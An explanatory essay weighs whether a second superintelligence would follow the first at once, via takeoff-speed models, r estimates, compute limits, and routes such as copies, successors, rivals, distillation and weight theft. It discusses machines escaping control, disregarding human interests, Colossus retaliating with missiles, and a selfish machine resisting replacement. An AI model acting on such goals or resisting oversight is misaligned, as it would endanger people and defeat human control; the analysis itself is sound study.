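# Would a second superintelligence follow the first at once, and would the two leave humans behind?

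## Where the claim comes from and what it consists of

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields of thought. According to one speculation, a second superintelligence would appear almost immediately after the first. The two would then talk to each other in ways that people could not follow, and they would lose interest in people.

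The speculation has no single author. Its parts appear in a 1962 essay by the British statistician I. J. Good, in remarks by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin published in 1979, and in a good deal of science fiction. The parts depend on one another less than they seem to, so a person can accept some and reject the rest.

### Good's two machines

Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he and Alan Turing talked about intelligent machines. By 1962 computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but they could do little else that resembled thought. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* sketched a route to far greater machine intelligence. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the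 baby Newton and better" for slightly more. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, meaning far faster progress than ever before.

He thought it would be economical for several such machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one. This would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members can communicate only by speech, which is slow. He did not try to work out how the link would function because he expected the machines to suggest a method. If the link were close enough, whether to count the machines as one or several would be only "a matter of definition".

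A few lines later, Good supposed that America and Russia build the first two machines. He wrote that they need not come into conflict, because they could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government and added a joke ("Oracles of the world unite!"). But just before the joke he had said that there ought, sooner or later, to be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. Good thus raised both outcomes on the same page, and only his word "presumably" favours the merger.

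Good's essay lacks much of the later speculation. It has two machines because two rival states each build one, not because the first leads to the second. The machines also stay involved with people. They give political and economic advice, partly to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they have caused, and they design simple robots that take orders from people. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and remain good only for work such as translation and information retrieval, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He was badly wrong about the date, which is a reason to distrust his dates but has little bearing on whether two such machines would link up.

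Three years later came the passage that most people know. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), developed talks that he had given in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note in the paper that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
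2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. The last step of his argument is weak, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the next one is or how long the work takes. Whether the growth would be sudden is disputed separately. Good was also optimistic about the costs. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, he thought it fairly probable that doubling the money would make it ultraintelligent.

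The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the passage usually drop its final clause. Good's claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a demanding condition, because it requires a machine that will explain itself and an explanation that people can understand and act on. Good's safety plan, so far as he had one, therefore depends on communication between the machine and its makers.

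Good later changed his mind about whether such machines would be good for humanity. The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, whereas in 1962 he had imagined the machines of two rival powers joining up for everyone's benefit. In the note, as Barrat quotes it, he does not retract anything he had said about how an intelligence explosion would work, so it seems that a person can keep that belief and still reverse their view of whether the result would be good.

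### Sam and George

Fredkin's remarks come from interviews in Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He imagines two artificial intelligences and guesses that when they want to talk, they will move right next to each other to communicate over a very wide band. A visitor might recognise them as Sam and George, knock on Sam, and ask what the two are talking about. Sam will answer "Things in general", because Sam has no way to tell the visitor. Between the knock and the "t" of "about", Sam will probably have said more to George than all the people who have ever lived said in their whole lives.

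Fredkin gives no calculation for this, but a claim about how much one machine can send to another in a second or so can be checked with arithmetic, unlike most of the speculation.

He concludes from this scene that there will be very little communication between machines and humans, for two separate reasons. Sam cannot put the conversation into terms that a visitor could understand. Sam also may not care to, since people will hear from the machines only if the machines "condescend to talk to us about something that interests us". A machine might be able to write a good summary but never bother, or be eager to explain but fail. Good's condition about docility would not be met in either case, but the remedies would be quite different.

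Elsewhere in the interviews, Fredkin says he expects AIs with goals of their own to arrive eventually "no matter what we do", though he grants that there may be a way to postpone or even avoid this. He thinks it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner as a slave. Once such machines start to get smart, he expects them to do in hours what took human societies tens of thousands of years, so a single laboratory (he names Stanford's) might suddenly have immense power. He also expects hardware to become so cheap that a paper boy could buy a suitable machine with a month's savings. These last two predictions are in tension, because cheap hardware is a reason to expect many builders and therefore a second machine, while a laboratory with immense power might decide to prevent one.

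The same ideas appear in novels and films. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two start with mathematics and soon exchange theories beyond human science faster than anyone can monitor. When the line is cut, they respond with nuclear missiles. The machines in Brian Aldiss's *Neanderthal Planet* (1969) keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve, find them largely uninteresting, and eventually disappear. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), two Pentagon supercomputers give up on war. One of them, Honest Annie, stops communicating with her creators entirely, according to Cannonball Read (2021), a site for readers' reviews. Golem lectures to human audiences before its own "inexplicable departure from the human world", in the words of Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013),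 a group of operating systems creates a more intelligent one, and later they all leave for somewhere that the operating system Samantha cannot explain to the man who loves her. These stories are part of the idea's history, but they are not evidence that anything of the kind would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias" in fiction, a pull toward scenarios that make a good plot.

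### Some terms

The definition of superintelligence at the start closely follows Bostrom's from 2014. Good's definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" is slightly stricter, because the machine must far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, while a superintelligence may have a few weak spots.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds up. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years or decades, with months in between. An intelligence explosion need not produce a fast takeoff, though people often treat the two as the same thing. If every round of improvement has to wait for new chip factories or long experiments, progress can keep accelerating for ten years before it reaches superintelligence, which is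 a slow takeoff.

In a unipolar outcome one superintelligence shapes the future, and in a multipolar outcome several do. The speculation begins with a multipolar outcome but ends with a unipolar one if the two systems merge, as Good imagined. His remark about "a matter of definition" is somewhat persuasive in that case, because two systems that share every thought and pursue one goal are only physically separate. Sam and George differ because a conversation, however fast, leaves each of them with its own goals.

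### Six premises

Taken apart, the speculation consists of six premises.

1. The first system rises fast, from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.
2. A second system reaches superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. The first system does not stop the second.
4. The exchange between the two exceeds human speed or human understanding.
5. The two cooperate with each other and not with humans.
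6. The two disregard humans, which means that human interests carry no weight in what they do.

No single text seems to argue for the whole chain. Good's 1962 essay describes explosive progress and two closely linked machines, but it points toward machines that go on advising people. Fredkin describes a sudden rise, a conversation between machines that humans can't follow, and independent goals. But he starts from two machines without saying how far apart they arrived, and machines that talk a great deal need not be on the same side. More recently, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separated some of the steps, reviewing the evidence for three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it comes, vastly superhuman AI will probably follow through an intelligence explosion; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would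 do enormous good. None of these claims is about a second system. The first also falls outside the speculation, which only concerns what happens once a superintelligence exists.

The premise that a second system follows soon is vague, because "a second system" can mean at least three things: a rival's product, as with Good's Americans and Russians; a successor that the first system designs, as in the 1965 passage; or a copy of the first system on other computers. Given the hardware, a copy could exist within minutes, so the premise is almost trivially true of copies. It is also less interesting, because a copy that starts with the same goals may not count as a second mind, and it would not be very surprising if the two cooperated. It is much less clear how soon a rival's system would arrive, or whether it would have anything in common with the first.

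Some of the premises are also in tension. Suppose a rival has a lag of three months, meaning that it reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. If the takeoff from human level to superintelligence lasts three years, the lag is only a twelfth of that time, and the rival is close to superintelligence when the leader reaches it. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the rival is still two and a half months short of human level when the leader becomes superintelligent. In both cases the leader is the only superintelligence for three months. But the faster the leader rises, the larger the difference in capability that a given lag produces, and the weaker the rival it would have to stop. Someone who finds a very fast rise plausible should therefore be less sure that nothing will stop the second system, unless the lag is also only days.

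The probability that all six premises hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the sixth. If someone gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. With 0.6 for each, it is about 0.05. These numbers are only illustrations, and they don't offer much comfort, because they measure the probability of the full story exactly as told, and the parts that people have reason to worry about can come true without the rest.

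### Four outcomes

"Leaving humans behind" can mean that AI systems outpace people, exclude them, disregard them or harm them. Arguing for each of these outcomes requires different premises.

| Outcome | What it means | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpaced | People cannot match or follow the systems' thinking | One superintelligence, however slowly it arose; for an exchange that people cannot follow, a second system as well | Whether the systems still work for people |
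| Excluded | People have no part in the systems' exchanges or decisions | Systems that deal with each other and not with people, or a single system that stops dealing with people | Whether the decisions take account of people |
| Disregarded | Human interests carry no weight with the systems | A fact about the systems' goals | Whether people lose anything by it |
| Harmed | People end up worse off | Power over things that people need, together with disregard, hostility or a mistake | How bad the harm is, and whether people can undo it |

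Being outpaced is the least demanding of these, and it nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's *The Mind of the Machine*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". In the next sentence he left open whether people could retain some sort of control. He evidently did not think that being outpaced settles whether people keep control, and it doesn't, since plenty of people employ lawyers and engineers whose work they could not check line by line.

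Fredkin expected conversation between machines and people to end, as it does at the close of so many of the stories, but whether it ended or continued would be poor evidence of whether the machines gave any weight to people's interests. A patient under anaesthetic can't follow or join the conversation between the two surgeons at the table, yet they are discussing how to keep that patient alive. A swindler may talk to his victim every day, attentively and in plain language, and give the victim's interests no weight. An AI system that answers every question politely could be doing the same.

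The phrase "lose interest in people" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the systems stop paying attention to people, or that human interests stop counting in their decisions. The second meaning is the serious one, but indifference in that sense is different from wishing anyone harm, and on its own it doesn't hurt anybody. In Lem's book, Honest Annie falls silent and the humans carry on. Disregard leads to harm only if the systems want something that people also need, such as land or energy, and are able to take it. Harm can also come without disregard. Jones's Colossus, whose task is to prevent war, watches human affairs constantly and kills people by the thousand.

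Most of the alarming outcomes, then, require only one superintelligence, which could outpace people, stop talking to them, give their interests no weight and harm them. A second might check the first, fight it with people caught in the conflict, or make a bargain with it that leaves people out. Theorists of machine cooperation attempt to identify the conditions under which such a bargain is likely. In a one-page discussion in 1962, Good allowed that the two machines might fight but thought a merger more likely.

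## Would the first superintelligence arrive suddenly?

The speculation begins with a system that rises from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this premise in 2008, in a line that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes: past a critical point, "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". The usual case for it is Good's feedback argument, which later writers have developed into something like this:

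1. People improve AI systems by research. They think of changes to the software, test them, and keep the ones that work.
2. At some point AI systems can do all of this work as well as people can.
3. A company can run many copies of such a system, so it suddenly has far more researchers than before.
4. These researchers make AI systems that are more capable, or cheaper to run, which adds to the company's research capacity again.
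5. Each round therefore goes faster than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

The third step is easy to underrate. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They estimated that a company able to train a leading model in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies on the same computers, each writing about ten words a second, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But one copy may do less work than one researcher. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software becomes more efficient.

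The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a ratio that shows why. The speed at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). While people do the research, the effort grows about as fast as companies can hire and buy computers. Once the system does the research, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If the resistance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If the resistance falls, the doublings get shorter. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence goes up by the same amount each month, and every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

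Good's argument leaves out the denominator of this fraction. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

### A model with one unknown

To show how growing research effort competes with growing difficulty, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern holds, later doublings come faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each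 doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

The general version keeps the computers fixed and has two assumptions: research effort at any moment is proportional to software quality, and software quality grows as cumulative research raised to a power, r. This means quality doubles r times each time cumulative research doubles. For quality to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Research effort doubles along with quality, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

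If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 340 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 8 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | about 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 13 months |
| 2.4 | 0.67 | about 12 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 2, the tenth doubling takes five days, and quality would become infinite after just under 14 months. That can't happen, because software on a fixed set of computers can't improve forever, so r has to fall at some point.

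In the table, small differences in r below 1 separate years from centuries. Above 1, the exact value matters much less than the length of the first doubling, which sets the time scale for the rest. With r = 2, ten doublings take 3.3 times as long as the first, so the first would have to take eight or nine days for all ten to fit into four weeks. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time just after full automation would be a month or two, down from about six months when they wrote. Even an intelligence explosion in this model is therefore more likely to take months than weeks, and would not count as a fast takeoff.

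The arrival might still look sudden from outside. In the same r = 2 example, the last five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, all happen in the final two months. Progress that later fizzles can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year before progress becomes very slow.

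No one knows how many doublings lie between a human-level AI researcher and a superintelligence. Ten is only an example. If three are enough, even a fizzle might reach superintelligence. If it takes 40, r would have to stay above 1 for a very long stretch.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for several fields. Eth and Davidson give Epoch's central estimate for image recognition as 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The ends of that range correspond to eight years and one year in the table above. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently systems learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical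 satisfiability problems. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, are less sure. Their estimates for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models put a lot of probability above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and they think the measures of both research input and software progress are very imperfect. For example, counting researchers ignores that the average researcher in a booming field may be better or worse than the average ten years earlier. It seems a more serious problem for the question of a sudden takeoff that researchers had far more computing power every year as well as more colleagues. An estimate that counts only people attributes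 to them the progress that the extra computers made possible, so it probably overstates how much a larger workforce could do without more computing power.

In the more recent *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard) and research input both triple every year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the line. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Because changing this one input moves r from "knife-edge" to "explosion", the result does not deserve much weight.

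### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The simple model starts when AI systems do all the research. In 2026, when people and AI systems shared the research, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, asked whether the loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating without outside growth in staff or computing power.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r = 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the next doubling of efficiency to take the same time. That is about 15 percent more research effort per point, and progress accelerates if the increase is larger.

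The actual gain per point was apparently lower than 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although they seem to be getting stronger.

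This is a rough calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The fourfold gain comes from engineers' estimates of their own work, which people judge poorly. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the right number is 2, the return is only about 4 percent per point. But the return could also be above 9 percent now, because that figure is an average over more than a year and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

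Anthropic also looked at its overall pace, and in September 2026 it found no sustained doubling due to AI. This is consistent with the engineers' fourfold figure, because code is only one of the things a new model requires. A programmer who writes code four times as fast still waits for the same training runs and attends the same meetings.

However, the absence of a visible speed-up is weaker evidence against self-amplification than it seems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research progress as sped up by feedback and slowed by the growing difficulty of further advances. In this model, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification, for instance because the researchers are very productive. The model also allows for an explosion across the field as a whole, driven by companies learning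 from each other's improvements, even if no single company's feedback loop is strong enough to produce one.

Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different things, and none is about superintelligence arriving within weeks. But better definitions would probably not end the disagreement, because Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar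 training who look at the same data in the same organisation still disagree sharply about timelines.

### The Riemann proof and Wang's warning

The argument about speed became front-page news in November 2026 because of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, having found it with an internal version of Claude. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of the process. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, read his post as an implicit response to Alpöge's claim, which it described as unverified.

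That description was already out of date. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated November 21, certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

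The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the proof.

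In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky connects the proof to takeoff. He says its methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He adds that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that a given intellectual task is out of reach for AI. Generalising from mathematics to AI research is shakier, because Lean can check millions of steps quickly and with near certainty, while a change to the way a large model learns may show its value only after a long and expensive training run. Even then, a better benchmark score may not mean a better researcher. Some AI research is much closer to mathematics, such as making existing code run faster, and there the proof is some evidence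 against slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues had predicted this pattern in September, with breakthroughs in mathematics and other easily checked fields alongside sluggish progress in messier ones. Another reason for caution is that Alpöge had chosen the direction himself before Claude, as he put it, outpaced him.

Wang's warning adds little evidence. He presumably knows a lot about unreleased models, but he also runs a lab whose stated aim is superintelligence, and his post contains no measurement that outsiders could check.

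### Experiments of fixed length

Luuk bases a critique of fast takeoff on the fact that thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster. In his model, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, and intelligence affects only which hypothesis it tests next. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

In a simple model, an agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1, and a fraction p of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. The agent picks the best hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of a useful test is b + (1 − b)p. If half of all hypotheses are useful, a very intelligent agent (b = 0.9) makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary one (b = 0.1). If one in ten is useful, it is 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9.

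Luuk calls the result a fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas are bad, and the total time still depends on how long the tests take. In his simulations, a perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital field and about 900 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents, and nobody knows what b is for a human scientist. If b is one in a thousand, the ceiling is close to a thousand. In the model, a cleverer agent also cannot design a shorter test or learn more from each one, which is a large part of what good experimenters do. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields allow far faster trial and error. AI research is mostly digital, so his argument is stronger against a superintelligence that invents new materials in a week than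 against one that rewrites its own software.

Digital research has slow experiments too. Training a new generation of a large model can take months, and adding brilliant researchers can't reduce a four-month run to a few days. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms shorten training. When efficiency doubles, a four-month run takes two months. They are right, but a company that uses the doubling to shorten a run can't also use it to train a more capable model. Training time would therefore slow an explosion without necessarily stopping it, and a takeoff of a few days is hard to believe unless systems can improve without a full retraining.

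### Scarce computing power

Most experiments in AI consist of training a model, which takes computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If a laboratory's workforce grew a thousandfold overnight while its computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power as before, and many would presumably have to wait to run their experiments.

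How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. Eth and Davidson answer the objection as they answer the one about training time, by arguing that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same machines, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers.

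That works if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and there is some evidence that they aren't always. Algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Some improvements help only at large scale. In an extreme version, better algorithms raise capability only until they match the available computing power, and further improvements add nothing. But the pattern might instead exist because companies expected to have more computing power every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for different algorithms, but nobody has really tried that.

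The supply of computers would grow too, because a company with better AI earns more and buys more chips. This second feedback loop requires new factories, power stations and planning approval. Local opposition helped to end at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An intelligence explosion that depends on this loop would therefore take years.

### Harder ideas

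The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, because researchers take the easy ones first. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

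The example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Over those four decades or so, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Chip research became much harder, but its returns were still far higher than an explosion would have required if denser chips could have done the research themselves. The simple model already includes diminishing returns, and its prediction depends on how steep they are.

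Thorstad's case is stronger when he questions whether rapid growth would last. An estimate of r from ten years of human research is weak evidence about the twentieth doubling, after people have stopped taking part. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways a burst of progress might end. Some improvements have a low ceiling: a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In other cases AI speeds up one part of the work but not another, until the slower part accounts for nearly all the cost. No one knows whether the burst would end before or after superintelligence, because that depends on the unknown number of doublings.

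### More than one kind of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the assumption behind all of these models that intelligence is a single dimension. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, for example, and a squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of nuts. He therefore thinks that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and on his view there is no single scale of intelligence for an AI to move up, fast or slowly.

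Kelly is right that a single number for software quality leaves out a great deal. But a feedback loop could run on just the particular skills that AI research takes, so the argument for it doesn't depend on general intelligence being one quantity. A system that greatly exceeded the best people at physics, law, strategy and nearly everything else would also fit the definition of superintelligence, even if nobody could rank its intelligence against an animal's.

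His objection is stronger against the idea that the skills would all arrive together. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. A system might become superhuman at designing AI in a few months and remain mediocre for years at things that are hard to test, such as judging which problems are worth working on. Or it might use its narrow skill to discover a much better way of learning, and the other skills could then follow quickly. In the slower case, the first superintelligence would not arrive on any particular day, and two laboratories might disagree about which of them had built it.

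## How soon would a second one follow?

If takeoff were slow enough that two laboratories could each plausibly claim to have built the first superintelligence, a second would already exist. If takeoff were faster, it would be clear which came first, and the wait for a second would depend mostly on where it came from. The second might be a running copy of the first, a successor that the first designs, a rival's independent system, or a stolen version or imitation. A copy could be running within the hour, while an independent rival might need months or years.

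### Copies and successors

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to Epoch AI's list of models. At two bytes each, they fill two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can send in under half an hour. The copy then needs only spare hardware to run. A company would probably start with thousands of copies, so there might never be a day when only one superintelligence was running.

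Whether the copies count as a second superintelligence depends on why we are counting. Good's test was how closely the machines communicate, but who controls them seems more useful here. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on competing projects, points out that different parties might control the instances of one very capable AI, which would then not act as a unit. Two copies working for two hostile governments could be opponents even if their weights were identical. For a story about two minds that meet, a second system should have its own goals or its own controller, which a company's extra copies normally lack.

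A successor takes longer, because the first system must do a round of research and, with current methods, train a new model. Late in an intelligence explosion this might take only days, as in the earlier example with r = 2. But the new version might replace the old one on the same computers, in which case there would still be only one superintelligence.

Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That would avoid the problem of selfishness, but it would not produce a second machine. A machine that cared only about its goals could also hesitate to build a successor unless it was confident that the successor would keep those goals.

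### Rivals

An independent rival needs the ideas, enough computing power and a training run that may last for months, but a second system could still follow within days because rivals work at the same time. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch later scored them at 155.6 and 155.9 on its capabilities index, a difference too small to matter. Both companies had been at work for months, and neither had built its model in response to the other's. Companies can also time a launch to coincide with a competitor's.

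The lag between two companies already doing the same thing is therefore the difference between their schedules. It is weak evidence of how long a rival would take to respond to a surprise. If the first superintelligence came from an idea nobody else had, a rival would have to learn the idea, adapt its software and then train a model, which could take much longer than any such lag.

A shortage of computing power matters less than one might expect. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, better algorithms would take about two and a half years to make up for a 16-fold gap. This comparison is rough, because a country's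 total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies have some other way to keep up. They rely partly on their own ingenuity, as when DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and partly on imitation.

### Imitators and thieves

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares trailing AI developers to cyclists, who face less wind when they ride close behind a leader. A follower can train its model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can also adopt efficiency gains that the leader has already proven, or buy the same training material later for less money. Ideas also spread through blog posts, spies and house parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind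 if they could not follow so closely. The second figure is much less certain because nobody has observed that situation.

Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a company that kept its first superintelligence to itself would give imitators no output to learn from. Similarly, ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held each model back for six months before release, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly change.

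Stealing the first superintelligence's weights is probably the fastest way to get a second one under different control. The thief gets the finished system as it was on the day of the theft and needs only enough computers to run it. One reader in Grace's discussion contrasted this with nuclear weapons. A country that leaves a shared nuclear project has to build its own reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas one that leaves a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. Two terabytes of weights would fit on a few of them.

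Bostrom thought that even a project that watched the leader closely would need months to switch to the leader's approach. The same reader asked why the project couldn't just run the leader's code. Another reader replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. Neither obstacle seems likely to delay a rival for long if it has stolen the weights and has similar chips. Both are more serious for a rival that has only seen what the leader did and has to rebuild it.

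### Past races

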